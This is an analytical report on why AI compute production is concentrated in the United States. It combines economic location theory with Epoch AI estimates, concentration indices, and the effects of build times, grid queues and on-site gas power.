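# Where AI compute is produced: why it is concentrated now and what could spread it

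## What compute is and what decides where a good is produced

AI compute is the processing that specialised chips do when they train an artificial-intelligence model or run a finished one to answer requests (inference). Companies use it themselves or sell it by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. The chips, of which Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best known, are housed in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy supplies of electricity, cooling and network cable. Most of this work now takes place in the United States. Many governments treat compute as a strategic resource, and Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a state can impose its rules more easily on machines inside its borders than on machines abroad. Whether the concentration will last is a question about where an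 industry locates, which economists have studied for two centuries.

### The chain from chip design to use

Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide the supply chain into four stages. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips. Factories, especially those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, manufacture and package them. Data-centre operators install and run them, and AI developers and other businesses use the output. This report is about the location of compute production, meaning where the chips run.

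Compute is produced where the chips run, which can be far from where they are made. Kajaani, a town in Finland, has a supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs designed by the American company AMD, and Finland didn't need its own chip factory to get it. Users can also be elsewhere, since a developer can send a training job to a data centre on another continent. A Finnish site owned by an American hyperscaler (one of the few companies with very large data-centre fleets, such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon) still counts as Finnish compute production, even if American law applies to some of what happens inside it.

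### Resources, scale and trade costs

Some inputs, such as fertile land and ore, are found only in certain places. Ricardo (1817), in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, showed what follows from this with three plots of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn for the same outlay. When the population is small, farmers use only the best plot. As demand grows, they add the second plot and then the third, and the price of corn has to cover costs on the worst land in use. The owner of the best plot can then collect 20 quarters in rent, the owner of the second 10, and the owner of the worst nothing. Ricardo applied the same rule to mines, and economists now call this profit resource rent.

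So production concentrates at the best deposits and moves to poorer ones only as demand outgrows them. Producers may first invest more in the best sites. In Ricardo's example, investing more capital in the best land yields another 85 quarters, while using that capital to open a poorer plot yields 80. Where deposits are very unevenly distributed, a few countries produce most of the output. *Commodity Trade Matters* (Fally and Sayre, 2018) explains the concentration of many raw materials this way.

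Whether a deposit also attracts the industries that use its output depends on how they use it. Weber's *The Location of Industries* (1909) proposed a test called the material index, which is the weight of the inputs that come from particular places divided by the weight of the product. The input weight excludes materials available anywhere, such as water, or brick clay in much of Germany. If the index is one or less, the best site for the factory is near its customers. Above one, a site near the deposits starts to become better. Fuel is the extreme case, because none of its weight ends up in the product.

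Compute seems to take Weber's extreme case to its limit, since it uses up electricity and its product weighs nothing. But producers can buy electricity almost anywhere, which would make it what Weber called a "ubiquity" and leave other factors to decide the location. Weber also recognised that ubiquities can run short. Barley grows in many places, but it becomes a localised material for a brewery that needs more than the neighbourhood can grow. The resource question for compute is largely how far the same has happened to electricity.

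Economies of scale favour producing at a few sites, but they don't favour any particular place. Some of a plant's costs are fixed, so its cost per unit falls as it produces more. The minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which cost per unit has mostly stopped falling. Once a country's own demand is several times that output, scale is no longer much of a reason to import.

Trade costs, by contrast, favour production near the buyer. They include anything that makes a good more expensive or worse for a distant or foreign customer, such as freight, tariffs, delay, legal obstacles and distrust. Venables (2019), in *Economic Geography and Trade*, reports that each doubling of the distance between two countries roughly halves their trade in goods. This is partly because of freight, but also because traders know nearby markets better and find it easier to build trust face to face and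 to deal with people in a similar time zone. Trade over the Internet also falls with distance, about two-thirds as steeply as trade in goods, so it would be a mistake to assume that a good delivered by cable has no trade costs.

Oil, computer chips and iron ore each illustrate mainly one of these forces. Oil shows how strongly the location of deposits can determine where a good is produced. Computer chips show how economies of scale can concentrate world production in a handful of factories, even though no mineral ties them to their sites. Iron ore shows the effect of transport costs, because it is heavy and cheap.

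### Delivered cost, with an example

One formula holds all of this together:

delivered cost from site *j* to buyer *i* = *t*<sub>ij</sub> × (*c*<sub>j</sub> + *F*/*Q*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *c* is the running cost per unit, counting everything that rises in step with output. For compute, that means electricity and also the chips, because doubling a site's output takes twice as many chips. *F* is the fixed cost of having a site, and *Q* is the site's output. The trade-cost factor *t* is 1 when distance and the border add nothing to the buyer's cost, and 1.2 when they add 20 per cent. A good resource lowers *c*, and a larger site lowers *F*/*Q*. *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography* (Krugman, 1991) uses the same ingredients and models the trade cost as an "iceberg", part of which melts on the way to the customer.

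Suppose that countries A and B each use 100 million chip-hours a year. In both countries, a site costs $2.00 per chip-hour to run, plus a fixed $100 million a year. (The figures are invented.) A single site in A that serves both countries spreads its fixed cost over 200 million chip-hours, so each chip-hour costs $2.50 to produce. If each country has its own site, each chip-hour costs $3.00.

| Trade-cost factor *t* | Import from A, per hour | Own site in B, per hour | Cheaper for buyers in B |
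|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3.75 | $3.00 | Own site |
| 1.3 | $3.25 | $3.00 | Own site |
| 1.1 | $2.75 | $3.00 | Import |

For buyers in B the answer flips at *t* = 1.2. Above that a second site pays, and below it production retreats to A.

The company that owns the site in A makes a different calculation. According to Vernon (1966), in *International Investment and International Trade in the Product Cycle*, a producer goes on exporting as long as marginal cost plus transport stays below the average cost of a new plant abroad. At *t* = 1.3, an extra hour for B costs the owner $2.75, of which $2.00 is production and $0.75 is delivery, so it would rather cut its price in B than build there. It would build in B only once *t* reached 1.4. Between 1.2 and 1.4, the outcome depends on whether a newcomer in B, perhaps with its government's help, gets a site running before the incumbent cuts its price.

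Changes in demand and running cost matter as much. If B uses only 25 million hours, its own site would cost $6.00 an hour against $2.80 at the site in A, and trade costs would have to more than double the price of imports before a local site made sense. Small countries therefore mostly import, unless something else intervenes. If demand grows fourfold in both countries, the buyers' switching point falls from 1.2 to about 1.06, and a modest trade cost is enough to justify a second site. If cheap power cuts B's running cost to $1.40, a single site in B can produce for both countries at $1.90 and deliver to A at $2.09 when *t* is 1.1, so all new production would go to B. At *t* = 2, the same imports would cost A's buyers $3.80, and A would keep its own site. Low trade costs therefore favour having few sites and make differences in running cost matter more in deciding where those sites are.

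Brainard (1997) tested this idea on multinational companies in *An Empirical Assessment of the Proximity-Concentration Trade-off between Multinational Sales and Trade*. The companies produced more abroad, relative to their exports, where transport costs and trade barriers were higher, and less where economies of scale at the plant were large relative to those of the company. This evidence is not conclusive, because Brainard could not reject a model with only country and industry effects. But Helpman, Melitz and Yeaple confirmed the trade-off in a study that drew on firm-level data for American multinationals.

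In the two-country model of Brainard's *A Simple Theory of Multinational Corporations and Trade*, companies are more likely to have plants in both countries when transport costs are high relative to the fixed cost of a plant, and when economies of scale arise more at the level of the company than of the plant. For example, a hyperscaler can write its data-centre software once and use it at fifty sites. Savings of this kind concentrate production in a few companies, but not necessarily in a few countries.

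### Clusters, and why production may leave them

Firms also gain from being near one another, an advantage that economists call agglomeration. The formula leaves this out because it treats each site separately. The classic reasons for agglomeration, which Krugman takes from Alfred Marshall, are a shared pool of workers with the right skills, a market large enough for specialised suppliers, and know-how that passes between neighbouring firms. According to Venables, a city of five million typically has productivity 12 to 26 per cent higher than a city of half a million. Once researchers allow for able people moving to big cities, the estimates imply a difference closer to 5 to 10 per cent.

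Agglomeration can still have large consequences, because it reinforces itself. In Krugman's model, farmers stay put while factory workers move to whichever of two regions pays better, and take their spending with them. Under one set of assumptions, industry spreads over both regions when half of every shipment is lost in transit (*t* = 2) and gathers in one region when only a quarter is lost (*t* of about 1.33). The two regions start out identical, so a small head start decides where industry gathers. This result may not carry over to data centres, because it depends on workers who are also customers, and a data centre employs few people for its size. Krugman also says that the model does not explain where particular industries locate. If compute production reinforces itself in a similar way, the process probably involves AI developers and the suppliers of power equipment and construction.

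Existing centres also last because they have already paid much of their cost. In the example with cheap power, B could deliver to A at $2.09, but an existing site in A has paid its fixed cost and can keep operating at $2.00. For reasons like this, Venables expects an established pattern of production to survive a wide range of changes in trade costs, then reorganise quite suddenly once those costs pass some critical value.

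Vernon's theory of the product cycle gives a reason to expect production to spread eventually. While a product is new, its design keeps changing, buyers care little about price, and producers need quick contact with customers and suppliers, so they stay near the first big market even if costs are lower elsewhere. As the design settles, cost begins to matter and foreign demand grows large enough to support foreign plants. When the product is fully standard and sells on price, production may move to poorer countries. Within the United States, makers of cotton sheeting and mass-produced resistors moved to the low-wage South, while makers of fashionable dresses and custom electronics did not. Vernon thought that threats, such as a government that wants to replace imports or a rival that has just built abroad, set off such moves more reliably than opportunities did.

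Vernon's theory only partly fits compute. He expected poorer countries to attract standard goods that need a lot of labour, can be stored, and do not depend on reliable local power or skilled repairmen. Compute production needs little labour and a great deal of reliable power, and unused chip-hours cannot be stored. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect production to spread among rich countries, or towards cheap electricity, than towards low wages. In *The Product Cycle Hypothesis in a New International Environment* (1979), Vernon argued that the theory had lost some of its force because innovating companies already had subsidiaries abroad and national markets had changed. Hyperscalers also have subsidiaries abroad, so the wait between a first site at home and a second one abroad may be short.

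Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe this disagreement. Chips may be concentrated simply because new ones take time to spread from their first market, in which case they should become more evenly distributed. But if an early lead combines with scale economies to sustain itself, the concentration could be permanent, as it has been in many other industries.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure for telling which of these is happening is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page defines it for firms in a market, but it can also measure how concentrated production is among countries. If three countries produce 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a good, the index is 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. If the largest producer loses ten points of share to the smallest, the shares become 50, 30 and 20 and the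 index falls to 3,800. Three equal producers would give about 3,333, and a single producer 10,000.

Fally and Sayre apply the index in this way to nearly 170 primary commodities. In 2007, 81 of them scored above 2,500, so high scores are common among raw materials. Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the largest producers. If ten countries with 1 per cent each replaced the 10 per cent country in the example, the index would fall only from 4,600 to 4,510. Compute production could therefore spread to many new countries with little change in the index.

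## Where AI compute is today

About three quarters of the world's AI compute runs in the United States and roughly a tenth in China, with far less in any other country. These are estimates, because companies seldom publish how many chips they run in each country, and nearly all of them are based on work by one research organisation, Epoch AI. Epoch has listed known clusters of chips, followed chips through customs, worked out who bought them, and searched satellite images for the buildings that house them. These methods measure different things, and published figures often disagree because people quote one measure as if it were another.

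### Shares by country

The most quoted figures come from the list of clusters, which are large sets of AI chips wired together to work on one job. Epoch AI reported that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of global cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG that draws on this work, gives the European Union less than 5 per cent and the rest of the world 5 per cent.

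The list, documented in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), is weakest on China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who reuse the data, treat the Chinese totals as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and little about Chinese computing is public. The figures are also a year and a half old, which matters because world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Carnegie Endowment still cited them in 2026, but described a share of performance as a share of clusters.

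A newer estimate uses customs records, which can show where advanced AI chips go after packaging because nearly all of them are packaged in Taiwan. In figures released in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report on the release, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that the United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, so the American share was still rising.

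Customs data also have gaps. Chips may wait months after arrival for a building to be finished, and some leave the country again without a matching record. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Still, the cluster list and the customs records are different kinds of evidence, and their estimates of the American share are within a few percentage points of each other.

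### Why the figures for China differ

Published estimates of China's share of AI compute range from about 5 to 18 per cent. They differ mostly because researchers use different units and count different chips.

| China's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 18% | Number of AI chips |
| 15% | Performance of known clusters, May 2025 |
| About 12% | Computing power available to Chinese users, including smuggled chips and foreign cloud services |
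| 11% | Power capacity, in gigawatts, of chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones |
| About 10% | Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 |
| About 5% | Computing power of chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones |

Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3. China depends more on weaker chips, partly because of American export controls, so it has 18 per cent of the AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power. The average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

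Measuring compute by electricity also overstates the computing power of weaker chips, since a weak chip can draw nearly as much power as a strong one. The 11 per cent figure is in gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes it from Epoch's data on chip owners. The same forecast's 15 per cent for China is an assumption about 2031, unrelated to the 15 per cent in the cluster data.

The lowest estimates of China's share of AI compute leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated the smuggling in two ways, from alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from the volumes that dealers resell inside China, and the two results largely overlap. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a Chinese total of some 2 million, or 10 per cent of a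 world total of around 20 million. Without the smuggled chips, China's share falls to 6 or 7 per cent, not far from the low estimates.

China's share is larger in the cluster data than in the newer figures, even though the Chinese cluster entries are lower bounds. One reason is that the United States has added compute faster since May 2025. The list may also be missing many American clusters, which could make China's share of the known ones too high.

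ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share of world compute at an eighth, including what Chinese companies rent from clouds. That total suits the question of what Chinese developers can train, but some of the rented machines are abroad. The figure of about 10 per cent fits best for compute produced inside China, though customs records may miss some smuggled chips.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

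Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced the dataset behind this figure. Epoch assigns AI chip sales to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. A significant minority of chips ends up under "Other".

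The 71 per cent figure counts chips by owner, so the share located in the United States may differ. Epoch AI warns that the data track neither where chips are nor who uses them, and that American hyperscalers fairly often build abroad. When OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, for example, they count as Microsoft's. MUFG blurs ownership and location in a chart that says the United States "controls" about 75 per cent of frontier compute, because the cluster data behind it measure compute located in the country.

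A rough comparison suggests that American companies own more AI compute than is located in the United States. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the main American cloud providers account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, or 80 per cent. If 72 per cent of the world's compute is in the United States, American companies must have at least 8 per cent of it in other countries, which is nearly as much as China's entire share. The 8 per cent could be off by a good deal, because the two percentages come from different datasets with wide margins. The direction of the difference is more certain, because some compute in the United States belongs to foreigners and some American owners are not cloud providers, and both facts would make the amount abroad larger.

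Other parts of the AI supply chain show wider gaps between where companies are based and where production happens. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records which countries' companies supply each one and where the work happens. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while Vietnam hosts work on four. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's nationality nor the location of the work is enough to show that a government has control.

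### The satellite survey and the claim of 93 per cent

Epoch's fourth method is to find individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers follow leads from news and company announcements, then look at satellite images and building permits. AI data centres give off so much heat that most have rows of cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls. The researchers use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much electricity the computers use, and use that to estimate the number of chips. For one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

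In July 2026, Epoch AI's survey covered more than 60 very large sites, running or under construction, with about 12 million H100-equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that this was about 27 per cent of deployed AI compute and that three of the sites were in China. By September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites, with estimated coverage of 44 per cent. In early December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent.

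The survey is good for comparing individual sites. For instance, a large Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But the survey is a poor basis for estimating each country's share of compute. Most of its entries are American, even though Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to balance the coverage. Permits are harder to find in many other countries, and sites under 100 megawatts can easily go unnoticed.

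This bias may explain why Payden & Rygel's *The US leads the way in AI data centre capacity* (2026), a note from an investment firm, gives the United States a much higher share of world AI compute capacity, 93 per cent. The same text appears in GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World*, and neither version names a dataset. The figure most likely comes from treating a list of large sites, such as Epoch's, as if it covered the whole world.

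The 93 per cent figure does not fit with the firm's earlier one. Ten months before, Payden & Rygel's *Share of global AI compute by country* (2025) put the American share at 72 per cent. The 2026 note also states that American capacity more than tripled in a year. If the earlier world total is set at 100 units, tripling takes the United States from 72 units to 216. If that is now 93 per cent of the total, the rest of the world has 16 units, down from 28. Other countries would have had to lose about two fifths of their compute during a building boom. For their capacity to have stayed the same, American capacity would have had to grow about fivefold.

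### The Oxford census of 2024

Before any of these datasets appeared, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford, mapped the GPUs that hyperscale providers rent out through the cloud, which are one part of the industry. The researchers recorded which GPUs, if any, were available in each cloud region, a group of data centres that a provider offers to customers as one location. They classed countries with chips powerful enough for training as the "Compute North", countries with chips better suited to running finished models as the "Compute South", and countries with no public AI compute as "Compute Deserts". They then interviewed experts about possible reasons for these differences.

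The census showed where customers could rent GPUs, but not how many GPUs were there. A country with one modest cloud region and a country with dozens of full data centres could both be in the Compute North. The census is therefore useful for seeing which countries have any AI compute, but much less useful for measuring how concentrated it is.

The count also went out of date quickly. At the growth rate in the AI Index, the world's stock of compute increases about elevenfold in two years, so most of the chips now running were installed after the count. Chips that were good enough for training then may now be used mainly for inference. A census of public clouds would also miss many of the largest new sites. Meta, for example, has no cloud division, and a single AI developer may use most of a site.

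### Data centres of all kinds

The American lead is much smaller across all data centres, including those that run websites, company databases and ordinary cloud software. The International Data Center Authority's *Global Data Center Report (2026)* puts their worldwide electricity use at 67.7 gigawatts. The United States accounts for 29.2 gigawatts, or 43 per cent, followed by China with 8.5, Germany with 5.5, the United Kingdom with 2.0 and Japan with 1.7.

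Counting buildings gives much the same result. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz Trade that the United States has 45 per cent of the world's data centres. But a count of buildings treats a server room and a gigawatt campus alike, so the agreement with IDCA may be partly coincidence.

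Germany accounts for about 8 per cent of the world's data-centre electricity use, according to IDCA, while the whole European Union has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. A country can therefore have a large data-centre industry, with its builders, grid connections and network cables, and still have little AI compute. Speed, capital and early demand seem to have mattered more than these in the current boom.

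### Clusters within countries

Data centres also cluster within countries. Twenty metropolitan areas or states hold 60 per cent of hyperscale data centre capacity, according to August 2026 figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, reported in TechRadar's *America now dominates the world's biggest AI data centers*. This capacity includes ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Northern Virginia has nearly 12 per cent, with about 250 data centres in Loudoun County, outside Washington. The Beijing area is second with around 5 per cent, followed by Oregon, Iowa, Ohio, Dallas–Fort Worth, Dublin and Shanghai.

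Fifteen of the twenty markets are American. Dublin is the only European one, and Tokyo and Sydney dropped off the list in the past year. The largest cluster has only about an eighth of world capacity, so the American share comes from many places.

Growth is moving away from the oldest data centre markets. Hyperscale capacity in Texas rose by 71 per cent in a year, compared with 36 per cent worldwide, and Indiana and Tennessee also grew fast. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, says that Northern Virginia no longer features as strongly in companies' plans, and established markets are running into local opposition and limits on electricity.

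The largest AI sites follow this newer pattern. OpenAI's Stargate data centre is in Abilene, Texas; Colossus 2 is in Tennessee; Meta is building Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana; and Amazon has data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. None of these places is an old centre of the industry. Companies still sometimes build next to each other. While looking for a Meta site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch's researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites. This could be agglomeration, or all three companies may have wanted the same power lines and tax terms.

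Being in a particular cluster seems to be less of an advantage than being in the United States. When Northern Virginia filled up, much of the new capacity went to other American states, although Shanghai, Johor in Malaysia and Jakarta also grew strongly.

### The concentration index

The 2025 cluster shares make it possible to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for compute. With the European Union and "other" each treated as a single country, at 5 per cent apiece, the index is

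75² + 15² + 5² + 5² = 5,625 + 225 + 25 + 25 = 5,900.

This is more than twice the level of 2,500 that about half of Fally and Sayre's primary commodities exceeded.

Treating a bloc as one country always raises the index, because the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares. The effect is small here because the American share alone contributes 5,625 points. Replacing the last two groups with ten countries at 1 per cent each would still give an index of 5,860.

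Grouping countries distorts the concentration index more when the largest country's share is smaller. For data centres of all kinds, the five countries IDCA names contribute about 2,100 points. The other countries, which account for the remaining 31 per cent of electricity use, add at most about 75 points if none uses more than Japan. Counting them as a single "rest of the world" would add over 900 points and push the index above 3,000, making the industry look far more concentrated than it is.

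The index also depends on the dataset. The customs-based shares of 72 and 10 per cent give an index of roughly 5,300 to 5,450, depending on how the other 18 per cent is divided. This is lower than 5,900, but it doesn't show that compute has spread since 2025, because the two sets of shares measure different things and the American share of new compute has recently been above its average. Counting by the owner's country instead would raise the American share to about 80 per cent and the index to at least 6,400.

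## Why speed, capital and early demand favour a few countries

AI developers want more compute than data centres can now supply, so a site that opens soon can be worth more than a cheaper site that opens later. The delivered-cost formula compares sites that are already running, so it leaves out time to power, the wait between a data centre's approval and its first running chips. This wait is almost twice as long in Germany as in the United States or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Finland can also build fairly quickly but has very little AI compute, so speed doesn't explain everything. The American share also depends on which companies have the money to buy chips and where their first customers are.

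### What a late site loses

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's GB200 chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. About 39,000 chips would earn that much at $10 an hour each if they were in use 70 per cent of the time. If the site is delayed, this income arrives later and is therefore worth less.

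While a data centre waits for a grid connection, the money already spent on it earns nothing. Chips are the largest cost, but they usually arrive near the end of construction, so a delay may tie up less capital than one would expect. The loss is larger if the operator has agreed to fixed delivery dates for the chips and has to store them. Companies that borrowed also have to pay interest, and a long delay can force them to renegotiate the loan.

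AI developers also have reason to hurry because they can't make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. The think tank IFP calculated in 2024 that if a training run takes more than about 14 months, the developer would have done better to start later with newer chips and software. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that an early lead compounds because better models attract customers and help researchers build the next generation. Their argument is plausible, but they don't estimate the size of the effect.

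### The Carnegie model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same 100-megawatt site in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, they estimated twelve years of income and costs, discounting future sums at about 6 per cent a year after inflation. For later years, they added a value equal to eight times the site's average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. They valued the US site at about $10 billion.

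The table gives estimates of how much value a US site would lose from various changes. The estimates assume that a chip-hour sells for $10 at first and gets cheaper as newer chips come out, that chips are busy 70 per cent of the time, and that the operator replaces them every four years. The value for each country is the average of two calculations, one for a site that runs on its own gas generators until the grid connection is ready and one for a site that waits for the grid.

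| Change | Loss in value, $ million |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | 877 |
| Delay of one year | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Delay of six months | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to buyers | 172 |
| Gas turbines cost twice as much | 168 |
| Delay of three months | 178 |
| Immediate tax write-off for equipment ends | 61 |
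| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |

Lower building costs save relatively little, because most of the money goes on equipment that costs about the same everywhere. Chips, servers and other IT equipment make up about 80 per cent of the capital cost of a current AI data centre, and a projected 84 per cent for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, according to Bank of America figures cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At 80 per cent, a country where everything else was 30 per cent cheaper would reduce the total by only 6 per cent. The model uses an Epoch AI estimate of around 70 per cent, which would make the saving 9 per cent. India has much lower construction and labour costs than the United States but ranks below it because projects there take longer.

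The estimated time to power is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take between two and three years. The ranking by value largely follows these times. The UAE comes first, where a site is worth 3.5 per cent more than in the United States, although this leaves out the effects of the 2026 Gulf war. The United States is second and Germany last. The United States would rank first if its projects were nine months faster, and fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if they took a year longer.

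These changes in rank show how close the leading countries are. A one-year delay cuts a US site's value by about 5.5 per cent, so Finland, Canada and India must be within about 5.5 per cent of the United States before any delay. If companies followed the ranking, the UAE would get most of the new sites and Finland would be a serious competitor. The ranking therefore does not fully explain why 72 per cent of compute is in one country.

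### How reliable the build times are

The US estimate has the best evidence. Epoch AI takes construction start dates from its survey of large sites and normally assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Phillips-Robins and colleagues used Epoch's data on twenty US sites to calculate an average of 13 months for sites with their own power and 25 months for those on the grid. They raised these to 18 and 30 months, partly because Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects and partly because grid queues have grown.

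They are less confident in their estimates for the other countries. The UAE figure depends largely on one project, Stargate UAE, which began construction in mid-2025. Informa Connect reported that its first 200 megawatts were on course to start in 2026, which would be consistent with the estimate. The main evidence for grid-connected sites in India is two projects by one company, Colt.

Build times also vary more among individual projects than between the UAE and Germany. The sites that Epoch tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The two-month difference between the UAE and the United States is therefore too small to mean much. It also can't explain all of the UAE's lead in value, since even a three-month delay lowers a US site's value by only 1.8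 per cent.

GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that a 100-megawatt site would cost about the same in total in the UAE and the United States. Energy is cheaper in the United States, while buildings cost less in the UAE. This suggests that the UAE has no large cost advantage apart from speed. The comparison leaves out differences in grid connection time, so it does not test the UAE's advantage in speed.

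### How much depends on a high chip price

The finding that delays matter more than electricity prices depends on compute being very profitable. In the Carnegie model, 5 per cent more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 per cent, or roughly $850 million, because most costs stay the same. A fall in revenue should have the opposite effect.

The cost of a delay depends on the value of the site. Delaying $10 billion by a year at a 6 per cent discount rate costs $566 million, close to the model's $543 million. A less profitable site loses less by opening late, but doubling the electricity price adds the same cost as before. The following table is a rough calculation from the published results, assuming the chip price is lower by the same percentage every year.

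| Starting price of a chip-hour | Value of a US site | Loss from a one-year delay | Loss if electricity price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10.0 billion | $543 million | $441 million |
| $9 | $8.3 billion | $450 million | $441 million |
| $8 | $6.6 billion | $360 million | $441 million |
| $7 | $4.9 billion | $270 million | $441 million |

The losses from electricity costs and from a one-year delay are equal at a price of about $8.90. That is only 11 per cent below the assumed price, so electricity could easily become the larger loss. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that power costs matter more when profits are lower.

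The $10 assumption is close to recent prices. Two other chips of the same Blackwell generation rented for $9.52 and $10.85 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). But large customers with long contracts usually pay less than these short-term rates, and many new sites are built for them.

The model may also underestimate the cost of delay. Its $543 million figure is roughly the cost of receiving the same income a year later. But if today's high prices last only a few years, a site that opens late will never earn some of that income. A shortage that is about to end would therefore make speed more valuable for projects that can still open in time.

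### Grid queues

Companies can ship chips to almost any country, but a large power connection has to be built on the spot. The grid operator first studies whether its lines and substations could carry the new load at the busiest hour of the year. If they can't, someone has to build new lines or install larger transformers. According to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver a large transformer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected these waiting times for new data centres from the International Energy Agency and local reports:

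| Place | Reported wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Up to 10 years |
| Germany | Up to 7 years |
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| Kanto, the region around Tokyo | More than 5 years |
| Spain | 3–5 years |
| California | 3 years |
| Italy and Malaysia | Under 3 years |
| United States as a whole | 1–3 years |

The waits partly reflect how countries run their queues. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, and industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two thirds of data-centre requests disappear when applicants have to pay. The queue for large users in Texas had reached about 410 gigawatts by April 2026, according to Electrical Contractor. That is many times what the world's data centres use, so most of it can't represent real projects.

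Texas also lets new power plants connect before all the grid upgrades are finished, if they agree to cut output when lines are overloaded. Plants there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States. In the UAE, the government can tell state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. Karen Young, an energy scholar at Columbia University, argues in MEED's *Gulf seizes AI opportunities* that expensive projects are easier to permit and build where a few people control both the money and the decisions. This is her judgement, and there is still little evidence from finished Emirati sites.

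### On-site gas power

American developers often avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, got its permit for ten gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and its first phase was running less than 18 months after construction began. xAI used about 460 megawatts of turbines at its Colossus site in Tennessee. On-site power can let a data centre start operating a year or more sooner, and according to the research firm Cleanview, developers expect to use it at about 30 per cent of planned US data centres.

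Most operators treat gas turbines as a temporary source of power until they get a grid connection. Electricity from turbines usually costs more than grid electricity, and the turbines pollute and are hard to manage at sites that need several gigawatts. They are also in short supply. The manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028, and delivery of large turbines now takes two to three years or more.

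Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that without on-site power, American build times would look more like Germany's, but their estimates suggest a smaller effect. A US site that waits for the grid takes 30 months, still a year less than the German average of 42 months, and that average includes sites with on-site power.

On-site power has nevertheless helped the United States avoid a shift of most new AI capacity abroad, which IFP warned in 2024 would happen unless the country added power faster. IFP expected AI data centres worldwide to need over 130 gigawatts more power by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 gigawatts, and it recommended on-site generation as the quickest remedy. So far the American share of compute has risen.

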